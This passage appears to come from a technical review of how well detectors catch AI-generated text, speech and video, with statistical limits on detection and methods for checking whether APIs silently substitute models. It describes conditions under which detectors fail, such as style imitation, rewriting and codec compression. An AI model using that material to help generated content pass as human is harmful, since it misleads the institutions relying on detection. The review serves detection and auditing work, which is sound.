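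Training a detector on samples of a model's text doesn't always solve the problem. A detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) measures how meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. It was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither of which it had trained on, but only 69% on GPT-5. Training on GPT-5's text narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If a model's writing lacks the trait that a detector measures, training on more of that writing won't add the trait.

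### How commercial detectors compare

Companies that sell text detectors can buy samples from every major model. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

The dataset contains 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four language models each wrote their own version of every passage, with the same content and roughly the same length but different wording. The table shows each detector's error rates, in percent, at a threshold of 0.5.

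| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1 | 16.1 | 37.3 | 18.8 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

OriginalityAI's misses come mostly from its threshold. Its AUROC on Claude Opus 4 was at least 0.984 for every kind of text. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each kind, OriginalityAI missed less than 5% of that model's passages. RoBERTa's low miss rates are not evidence of accuracy, because it flagged nearly everything as AI-written.

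Jabarian and Imas also compare the detectors under a policy cap, the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

With 1,992 human passages, a cap of 0.5% allows nine false alarms. Pangram had none at the default threshold, which is good evidence that its false alarm rate on similar text is below about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also applied a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test a rate that low. The human passages came from public datasets that vendors may have trained on, so false alarms could be more common elsewhere. Because the only open detector tested dates from the time of GPT-2, the results are weak evidence of how Pangram compares with a newer open method such as Binoculars.

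Pangram and GPTZero also did well on real admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both rarely labeled these essays "AI", though their false positive rates rose considerably when "mixed" labels were counted too. The researchers couldn't estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

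AI text is harder to detect on web pages. The study of web content set the open Pangram model's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, but on pages from the study's control data, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual pages. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have caused many of them. A defender could find and correct such errors without access to any language model.

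### Tests on models from 2026

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a short, plain prompt, each detector missed at most 1% of 297 passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

The detectors did worse on imitations of particular authors. For each imitation, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then based the plain prompts on the topics of those pieces. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. The same models wrote the easily detected passages, so the detectors' familiarity with these models can't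 explain the difference. Samples from plain prompts evidently don't represent everything a model can write.

Detectors also miss some text that language models have rewritten. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts rewritten by language models. Pangram labelled between 27% and 45% of them fully human, depending on the field, and its miss rate varied strongly with the version of the model that rewrote them. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

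Vendors update their detectors every few months. Pangram released version 3.2 on February 27, 2026 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). When GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram generated 1,141 samples through OpenAI's API and flagged 1,135 of them without having trained on the model. Yet when it released version 3.3 in May, Pangram (2026) listed better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among the improvements. It also acknowledged in the announcement that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for several weeks. Good results on the day a model is released therefore don't guarantee good results on the text people later produce with it.

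Pangram 4 had similar trouble with the next generation of models. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of scientific text with a lot of mathematics, Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. The unusual subject matter could account for some of this, but the study's own detectors, built for this kind of text, also caught clearly fewer passages from these two models than from older ones. *SnapJudge* then added 269 passages from GPT-6 Astra and 881 from Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data, about 1.5% of the total, and detection clearly improved. None of the human passages in these tests triggered a false alarm before or after retraining.

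### A limit that weights cannot remove

If a model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could tell its text from theirs. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how detection deteriorates as a model approaches that point. Let m(s) be the probability that the model produces a text s, and h(s) the probability that people do. The total variation distance between them is

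TV = ½ Σ |m(s) − h(s)|

where the sum covers every possible text. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

At any threshold, a detector's catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible curve of catch rate against false positive rate therefore starts at TV, rises in a straight line and stops at 1. The area under that curve gives the limit

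AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.68, even with access to the model's weights. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector could catch at most 21% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. A text watermark can raise the limit on detection by making the model's output less like human writing.

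Access to the model's weights can only help a detector get closer to the limit on accuracy. The best possible detector flags a text s when m(s), the probability that the model would produce it, is greater than h(s), the probability that a human would. Someone with the weights can calculate m(s) if they also know the prompt, but nobody has an exact formula for h(s).

How detectable current models' text is depends on the total variation distance (TV) between it and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this distance shrinks as models improve. They found this in small artificial languages, where they could calculate TV exactly, and in GPT-2 models of increasing size. For GPT-2, they could only estimate TV by sorting all tokens into five groups and comparing sequences of groups. Because grouping tokens can lower the measured distance but not raise it, the real distances may be much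 larger than their estimates.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the total variation distance between human and model text depends closely on a model's size, because DetectGPT still worked on the largest models they tried. They add that developers now train models for goals other than imitating human text, such as pleasing human judges, which could keep this distance large.

Detectors that work also put a lower limit on the distance. Rearranging the formula gives

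TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

Pangram's lowest AUROC in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.998, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.93 for text of that kind. The theoretical limit therefore did not prevent detection of ordinary output from the leading models of 2025. The distance could be much smaller for a model that imitates one author, which Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem also covers.

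### How more text raises the limit

The limit for a single passage doesn't apply to a collection. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, note that someone investigating a suspected bot can usually read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and come from the same source, the distance between a collection of n machine posts and one of n human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

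Suppose that 60% of a model's posts have some feature, such as a certain kind of opening, and 40% of human posts have it. Checking one post for the feature gives an AUROC of 0.6. Counting the feature in 25 posts raises it to about 0.93, and in 50 posts to about 0.98. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) log(1/(1 − AUROC))

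so halving the distance between human and machine text means collecting about four times as many samples.

A longer passage helps for a similar reason, but its sentences depend on one another, so they add less evidence than separate posts would. Consistent with this, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's AUROC fell as low as 0.963 on some groups of passages with fewer than 50 words. A teacher with one short essay can't make it longer, and adding the student's other essays helps only if the same writer or model produced them all.

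## Whether the findings hold for speech and video

Cloned voices and fabricated videos are more useful to an impersonator than still pictures or text. The amount of access a detector needs to the generator could also be different for speech and video, because phone networks and messaging apps compress speech heavily, and video gives a detector motion to examine as well as pictures.

### What gives synthetic speech away

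Most modern text-to-speech systems work in two stages. An acoustic model turns text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A vocoder then turns the chart into a waveform. Either stage can leave artifacts. According to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), older acoustic models smooth the spectrum too much and neural vocoders can add faint tones. Systems that instead join recorded fragments of speech leave irregularities in pitch.

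Detectors also learn shortcuts. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Ge, Patino and colleagues in which detectors relied on artifacts in the non-speech parts of recordings. A detector that relies on these parts can fail when somebody trims them, much as image detectors fail when a file format changes.

Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER). They adjust the threshold until the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings, and that share is the EER. Chance gives 50%. In the two-bell-curve approximation used earlier,

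EER = Φ(−d/2)

Like AUROC, the EER measures ranking, because finding the threshold takes a labelled test set.

In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how much detectable evidence each stage leaves. They converted genuine recordings into mel spectrograms and rebuilt the sound with vocoders. They then used F5-TTS, an open system, to generate the same sentences through one of those vocoders. The table gives the EER, in percent, of a detector trained on an older collection.

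| What the detector had to tell from genuine speech | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine speech rebuilt by the BigVGAN vocoder | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Genuine speech rebuilt by the Vocos vocoder | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| F5-TTS speech, with BigVGAN as the vocoder | 15.5 | 3.5 |

This detector found few traces of BigVGAN alone, and most of the evidence appeared when the acoustic model was added. Some of that evidence may be unnatural rhythm or intonation, which the experiment did not separate from other artifacts. Vocos left much clearer traces than BigVGAN. An open image decoder can often substitute for a closed one, but how well this substitution works for vocoders probably depends on the vocoder.

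When Shin and colleagues updated the acoustic model, the EER on LibriSpeech rose to 19.4%. They then adapted the detector with about 2,580 genuine recordings and a synthetic counterpart to each. The EER fell to 7.5% when the recordings came from VCTK, a different collection, and to 1.7% when they came from LibriSpeech itself. But adapting with the LibriSpeech recordings also raised the EER on one older benchmark from under 3% to over 8%. As with images, fresh samples improve the detection of synthetic speech but can cause forgetting.

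### Speech systems absent from training

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, which used speech from nearly 2,000 people, recorded on their own equipment. The training set contains fakes from eight systems, and the main test set contains about 542,000 fakes made in 16 other ways. Contributors tuned many of these to fool stand-in detectors, and seven of the 16 add a filter meant to defeat detection or voice-based identity checks.

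Two established detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had EERs of 36.0% and 29.1%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data reached 8.6%. Teams that could also use networks pretrained on large amounts of genuine speech did much better, and the best of them reached 2.6%. In the bell-curve approximation, at a 1% false positive rate, AASIST would catch about 11% of fakes, the best entry trained only on the supplied data about 66%, and the best entry overall about 94%. As with CLIP for images, features learned for another purpose helped detectors catch fakes from generators whose output they had not been trained on.

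Detectors had the most trouble with systems that were neither the newest nor the least accessible. In a fuller evaluation of the challenge, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that detectors limited to the supplied data had most trouble with MaryTTS, an old system that joins recorded fragments. For detectors with pretrained networks, MaryTTS was among the easiest systems and a public version of YourTTS was the hardest, even though the data supplied for tuning detectors included speech from another version.

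The best entry also shows how badly good rankings can translate into verdicts. The organisers scored each detector by a cost:

cost = 1.9 × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

The factor 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as harmful as rejecting a genuine recording, since (0.95/0.05)/10 = 1.9. With the best threshold, the winner's detection cost was 0.075. With the threshold the organisers set in advance, −log 1.9 or about −0.64, it was 1.0. The winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, where higher meant more likely genuine, so every recording scored above the threshold and passed, including the fakes.

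The organisers encouraged teams to submit calibrated scores but did not require them. The winner's decisions improved greatly when Wang and colleagues replaced each score y with log(y/(1 − y)), a transformation that requires no access to any generator.

### More generators and closed voice services

None of the 16 ASVspoof attacks comes from a closed commercial service. The same limit applies to *MLAAD* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of synthetic speech that began with 21 text-to-speech models. By September 2026 it covered 54 languages and 205 models drawn from Coqui and Hugging Face, two sources of open speech software.

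Müller and colleagues tested only the first version. They trained three detectors on each of four collections and tested them on eight. MLAAD and the 2019 ASVspoof collection were each the best training data for four of the eight. One detector trained on the ASVspoof data did very well on a later ASVspoof test but caught only 51% of the recordings in WaveFake. WaveFake contains only fakes, and an EER requires genuine recordings too, so Müller and colleagues report accuracy instead.

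In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) measured the effect of generator variety more directly. For a fixed number of training fakes, detectors did better when the fakes came from more generators. Training on 2,500 recordings from each of 16 generators gave the best overall result. Adding generators mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold and had a less consistent effect on the EER. Park and Owens saw a similar pattern with images.

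Huang and colleagues then trained a detector on 12,000 hours of speech, with fakes from about 175 generators, and tested it on nine commercial services. They requested 5,000 clips from each service, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of fakes caught by this detector and by an earlier one, which was trained on 74,000 hours chosen with less attention to variety.

| Service | Earlier detector | Huang and colleagues |
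| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| OpenAI | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MiniMax | 76.5 | 91.9 |
| ElevenLabs | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 | 39.9 | 87.3 |
| Average of all nine | 86.3 | 96.0 |

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that detectors can catch closed voice generators without their weights, but weaker evidence that detectors can do so without samples. They describe the generators as unseen, but their training data came largely from 17 public collections, which may include clips from earlier versions of some of those generators.

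All the clips in this test were synthetic, so it can't measure a false positive rate or an EER. At the same threshold, the detector averaged 97.4% accuracy on eight public collections that also contain genuine speech, so it wasn't flagging everything. But those recordings can't show how often it would flag a real customer on a poor phone line.

Several of the misses had little to do with access to the generators. The detector caught 98% of Qwen3's Chinese clips but only 76% of its English ones. A smaller version, trained on the same data, caught 92% of ElevenLabs' clips, six percentage points more than the larger one.

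Newer voice generators aren't always harder to detect. *RVCBench* (2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) for the detector AASIST that range from 0% to 57% across voice-cloning models. Its EER was 34% on a model listed as Higgs but 5% on Higgs TTS3, apparently a later version. Two other detectors also did much better on Higgs TTS3. If the detectors had trained on some of these models and not others, that could explain part of the range.

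### When genuine speech carries a generator's traces

Compression alone can make a speech detector much less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports tests on the same recordings before and after re-encoding, so the generators stayed the same. On the ASVspoof 2019 collection, the baseline detector's equal error rate was 0.3% with the original files. It rose to 8.0% with MP3, AAC or Opus compression at the lowest bitrate, but only to 0.4% at the highest.

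Neural codecs impaired detection more than conventional compression did. A neural codec compresses speech with one network and rebuilds it with another, so its output can carry traces much like a vocoder's. Re-encoding speech with one such codec, WavTokenizer, raised the EER to 21.1%. In ASVspoof 5, the neural codec Encodec also impaired detection more than conventional compression.

Neural codecs limit what speech detectors can gain from running part of a generator. Training on photographs copied through an autoencoder works well because ordinary photographs don't pass through one, but genuine speech may pass through a neural codec, since internet calls can use them. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* concludes that identifying a codec's traces is useful in forensics but doesn't show that speech is fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in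 Audio Deepfake Detection* describes how detectors trained on codec-rebuilt speech labelled as fake learn to associate the codec with fakery, and so may flag genuine calls.

### Frames and motion

A video detector can look for two kinds of evidence. Frame-level cues are artifacts in individual pictures, such as unnatural textures. Motion-level cues appear only when the detector compares frames, for example when an object changes shape as it moves. Many detectors measure motion by optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. If I(x, t) is the brightness at position x in frame t, the flow u(x) is the displacement for which

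I(x + u(x), t + 1) ≈ I(x, t)

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?*, trained separate classifiers on appearance, optical flow and estimated depth. All the fake videos in their training data came from Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator. They report high accuracy on videos from Sora, OpenAI's closed generator.

Some video detectors receive little information about motion. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) describes a test on 29 sets of videos, including some from Sora and Google's Veo 3, in which every detector received eight frames per clip, each shrunk to 224 pixels square. Eight frames from a five-second clip are more than half a second apart, too far to reveal flicker between neighbouring frames. Shrinking the frames also removes fine detail, so a poor result in this test wouldn't show that the original video lacked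 evidence of being synthetic.

### Open training, closed video generators

Later results on closed video generators conflict. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) combines individual frames, their frequency patterns and optical flow. It did well on CogVideo and Hunyuan, the open generators in its training data, and was 86% accurate on Jieyue, which it was not trained on. Its accuracy on Sora, Veo and Jimeng was poor and, according to the paper, needs significant improvement.

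It also did poorly on some clips from an open generator, Stable Video Diffusion. On one collection it was 97% accurate on a category labelled "Stable video" but only 37% accurate on clips the generator had made by animating a still image. A detector's accuracy can therefore depend as much on how people use a generator as on which one they use.

*TRACE* (2026) gives the most encouraging figures. Its detector examines trajectories, the paths that a video's content follows over time, and had an average precision of 95% on 11 test sets from generators outside its training data. Its lowest score was 84%, on Sora. The best competing method reached 70% on the 11 sets. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.52, about chance, for VideoSwin, a general video classifier, on the same list of generators, so the detector's design evidently matters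 a great deal.

Both papers call the whole list "closed-source", but it includes Open-Sora and versions of Wan, which are open models. The averages are therefore weaker evidence about closed generators than the label suggests.

Visible watermarks are another complication. *RobustSora* (2025) describes a collection of 1,070 visibly watermarked videos from Sora 2. A detector trained on such videos may learn to recognise the watermark and then miss a copy where it has been cropped out.

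Vahdati and colleagues made the early case for using samples from new video generators in *Beyond Deepfake Images* (2024). They found that image detectors failed on synthetic video because video generators leave different traces than image generators do. Detectors trained on video also had difficulty with new generators, but a few examples from the new generator were enough for accurate detection. The generators they tested are now old, and there is little published evidence of how many clips a detector would need from Sora 2 or Veo 3, so the number that worked in 2024 is a poor guide for building a detector today.

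### Detectors on media that people were sharing

Most of these tests use files that researchers generated or collected for the purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses media that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used largely by journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers kept only videos and images with realistic faces.

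Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checks and looking for signs of AI. In a second review of a tenth of the items, reviewers disagreed on fewer than 10% of those. The audio labels favour commercial detectors in any later comparison, because when sources didn't settle the matter, the team called a recording fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

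Chandra and colleagues tested nine open detectors as published, then retrained each on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | Medium | Its original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
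| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.55 for video, from nearly 1 to 0.51 for audio and from 0.97 to 0.54 for images. The paper's summary gives the fall for video as 50%, but these figures imply about 41%. Retraining recovered most of the loss for audio, less for video and little for images, possibly because there were few images to train on. The best commercial detectors were 89% accurate on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. All these detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current detectors or current fakes.

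### New generators or damaged files

Deepfake-Eval-2024 can't show how much of the fall in detector performance came from new generators. For most items, the generator is unknown, and there are no untouched originals to compare with the shared copies. The retraining data also introduced new subjects, languages and kinds of compression along with the new generators, so the gain from retraining shows that representative examples help, but not which of these differences mattered most.

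Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models such as Sora. After retraining, the gap was 5%. This suggests that unfamiliar generators caused part of the problem, although the researchers identified these videos only by their watermarks and appearance.

Other errors persisted after retraining and had no obvious connection with the generator. The audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, where they also missed more fakes, and 35% less accurate on silent clips. Video detectors still had trouble when only some of the faces were fake, or when someone had altered an object instead of a face. More samples of wholly synthetic video wouldn't train a detector to find small edits.

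Researchers could separate the effect of platform processing from that of an unfamiliar generator by starting with original files from a known closed generator and matching genuine recordings. They would post both to a platform, download them and run the same detector on the original and downloaded versions. The drop in performance would measure the damage from processing. Comparing the detector's results on the original generated files with those on original files from generators in its training data would measure the effect of unfamiliarity.

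### The access that speech and video seem to require

For speech, query access is probably enough to build a detector that catches most unprocessed output from a closed service. Huang and colleagues collected 45,000 clips from nine services, so sampling is practical, and a detector trained mostly on other generators already caught most of the clips. Access to the generator's weights seems less useful for speech than for images, because a vocoder or codec trace may come from legitimate processing of real speech.

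False alarms are the harder problem for speech, and a bank can't measure them with samples from a generator. Suppose one call in 1,000 to the bank uses a synthetic voice, and the bank's detector has the 2.6% equal error rate of the best ASVspoof entry. Fewer than 4% of the calls it flags would be fake. To reduce false alarms, the bank needs genuine calls from its own phone lines more than it needs another voice generator.

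For video, it's less clear what access a detector needs. TRACE's rankings and Chang and colleagues' result on Sora suggest that training on open models can be enough, but the failures on Sora, Veo and Jimeng suggest that some detectors need samples from the closed generators. Nobody yet knows how much access to a generator's weights would help. *DBINDS* (2025) explores running a diffusion model backwards to detect synthetic video, but researchers still can't get the closed generators' weights.

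## What auditors and researchers can establish through an API

Outsiders usually study closed models by sending prompts and keeping the outputs. They can then measure how often a particular detector catches the output of a particular model version. They can't tell from this how the detector will do on the next version, and they learn little about why the model behaves as it does.

### What 300 outputs can show

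Suppose a researcher requests 300 images from one version of a closed generator, and a detector flags 270 of them. The catch rate in this sample is 90%, but the rate over everything the generator would make from similar prompts could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a common way to find a 95% range for it. If p is the share caught and n the number of images, the range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

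For 270 images out of 300, this gives about 86% to 93%.

A detector that catches all 300 images in a test may still miss others. If its miss rate is 1%, it has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of catching all 300. In general, when a test of n items produces no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n.

Comparing two detectors takes more data than measuring one. If one catches 90% of 300 images and another catches 85% of a different 300, the true difference could be from zero to about ten percentage points. The researcher learns more by giving both detectors the same 300 images and counting the images on which they disagree. Suppose the first detector catches 20 images the second misses, and the second catches five the first misses. The difference is again five points, but if the detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about four times in 1,000.

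These calculations assume that each image is an independent sample. Ten images from one prompt often share a subject and style, so the detector tends to catch or miss them together. If k is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 300 images come from 30 prompts, ten from each, and images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 81 independent images, and the range widens to between 82% and 95%. Generating one image from each of 300 prompts costs the same and gives a better estimate.

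The test also needs authentic images. If the detector flags none of 300 authentic images, its false positive rate could still be about 1%, which is too high where synthetic images are rare. Ruling out such a rate takes thousands of authentic images.

### What the researcher has to record

A detector's catch rate depends on the mix of prompts used to generate the test images. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, detectors caught 76% of one generator's imitations of ukiyo-e prints but only 34% of its imitations of Realist paintings. A test with equal numbers of each would give 55%, and a test with nine ukiyo-e prints for every Realist painting would give 72%. Both figures would be correct, but readers would need the list of prompts to interpret either one.

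Researchers should record the generator's settings, including the resolution and quality mode for images, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) for text, and whether the model generated a whole picture or edited a photograph. They should also record the detector's version and threshold.

Researchers should keep files exactly as the API returned them and log any later compression or resizing. Without that log, two researchers could sample the same generator and report opposite results, because compression alone can defeat a detector such as SAFE. The authentic images need the same processing as the fakes, so that a detector can't tell them apart by file format.

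### Outputs and errors that outsiders cannot sample

A closed service refuses some prompts and blocks some images after generating them. Suppose a researcher sends 400 prompts and gets 300 images back, of which the detector catches 270. If someone bypassed the restrictions and obtained the other 100 images, the catch rate over all 400 could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%. The images most likely to be missing, such as sexual pictures of real people or scenes of political violence, are among those platforms most want to catch.

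Outsiders also cannot sample unreleased models or private fine-tunes. Testing a detector on a similar public model shows only how well it detects that model's output. To test it on an unreleased or private model, they would need outputs or early access from whoever controls that model.

Watermark checkers are hard to test when only the developer can run them. A researcher can make 60 images with the developer's generator, compress them and upload them to the checker by hand. If the checker finds the mark in all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of images like these. If it finds no mark in some, the researcher can't tell whether the checker failed to read the mark or the generator never added one.

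False alarms are even harder to measure. The detector for a well-designed watermark might wrongly flag a few photographs in ten million. Confirming a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million photographs, far more than a website that bans bulk queries allows. An auditor with the key could run that many checks or calculate the rate from how the scheme uses the key. Alternatively, the auditor could choose a large set of photographs that the company has never seen and watch the company run the test.

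### Whether the API still serves the same model

A version name in an API request doesn't guarantee that the same model answers every time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this among the practical obstacles for outside evaluators. Some providers switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and an update partway through an evaluation can invalidate earlier results.

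A detector test can easily fail to reveal that an API is using a substitute model for some requests. If a detector catches 90% of the named model's output and 50% of the substitute's, and the substitute handles one request in ten, the measured rate will be about 86%. The difference from 90% is within the ordinary uncertainty of a 300-image sample.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. They send the same prompts to an API and to a reference, such as a copy of the model running on the researcher's own computer. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token. The test statistic is

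average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average and answers from different sources match in 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the researcher can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time.

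In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power). Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where providers offer a model) serving four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

A difference between an API's outputs and those of the original weights doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers seemed less varied, which a change in sampling settings could explain.

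An outsider testing a closed model has no weights to use as a reference. They can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones instead, but this shows only whether the service has changed and can't confirm which model it originally served.

### Cheaper tests for silent changes

Gao and colleagues' test costs too much to repeat every hour on many endpoints. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the first token of each answer. They search for prompts on which the model has two first tokens almost exactly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by δ, the odds of choosing one over the other are

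e^(δ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With an exact tie the odds are even. If a small change to the model moves the scores 0.05 apart, then at a temperature of 0.01 the odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company, which hosts open models, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method needs suitable prompts, and in a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found none on 22%.

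An earlier method of detecting changes uses token probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month audit has about a 19% chance of spanning at least one change. But 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models, and none of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change.

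The same study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. It observed them for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule for tests without errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes a year. The observations also ended in 2025, so they are a weak guide to how often OpenAI changes its current models.

### Resellers and partial substitution

The risk of substitution is greater when a researcher buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial "shadow" APIs, reports that Gao and colleagues' test distinguished one reseller's GPT-5 from the official model. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is faithful to the official model, because the result covers only the prompts sampled. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that randomly substitute another model or behave differently when they recognise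 a benchmark.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a check that works on closed models. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and repeat each question many times. Different models tend to pick different options, so the pattern of choices can help identify the model. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests. They estimated the cost for four models, and it was less than five US cents for each.

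For each question, the test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if both services behaved identically. It then combines the p-values by a method that gives great weight to very small ones. With J questions and equal weights,

C = (1/J) Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and combined p-value ≈ ½ − arctan(C)/π

If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value is about 0.005. A clear difference between the services on one question is enough to expose a substitute, even if the other four questions show none.

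Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families and usually detected a complete substitution. However, they need a trusted official endpoint as the reference, and they can't tell from a mismatch whether the reseller swapped the model or only added a hidden system prompt.

Partial substitution is harder to detect, and access to the weights makes a large difference. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that scores each answer by how improbable it is under the model the provider claims to serve. The test adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as temperature, and counts the answers that are still improbable.

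In 13 of 16 experiments, the new test used 200 requests and had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute model that answered one request in ten. It flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. In the main experiments with fixed settings, a version of Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a substitute that answered one request in ten. The new test requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model.

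### Checking an image generator

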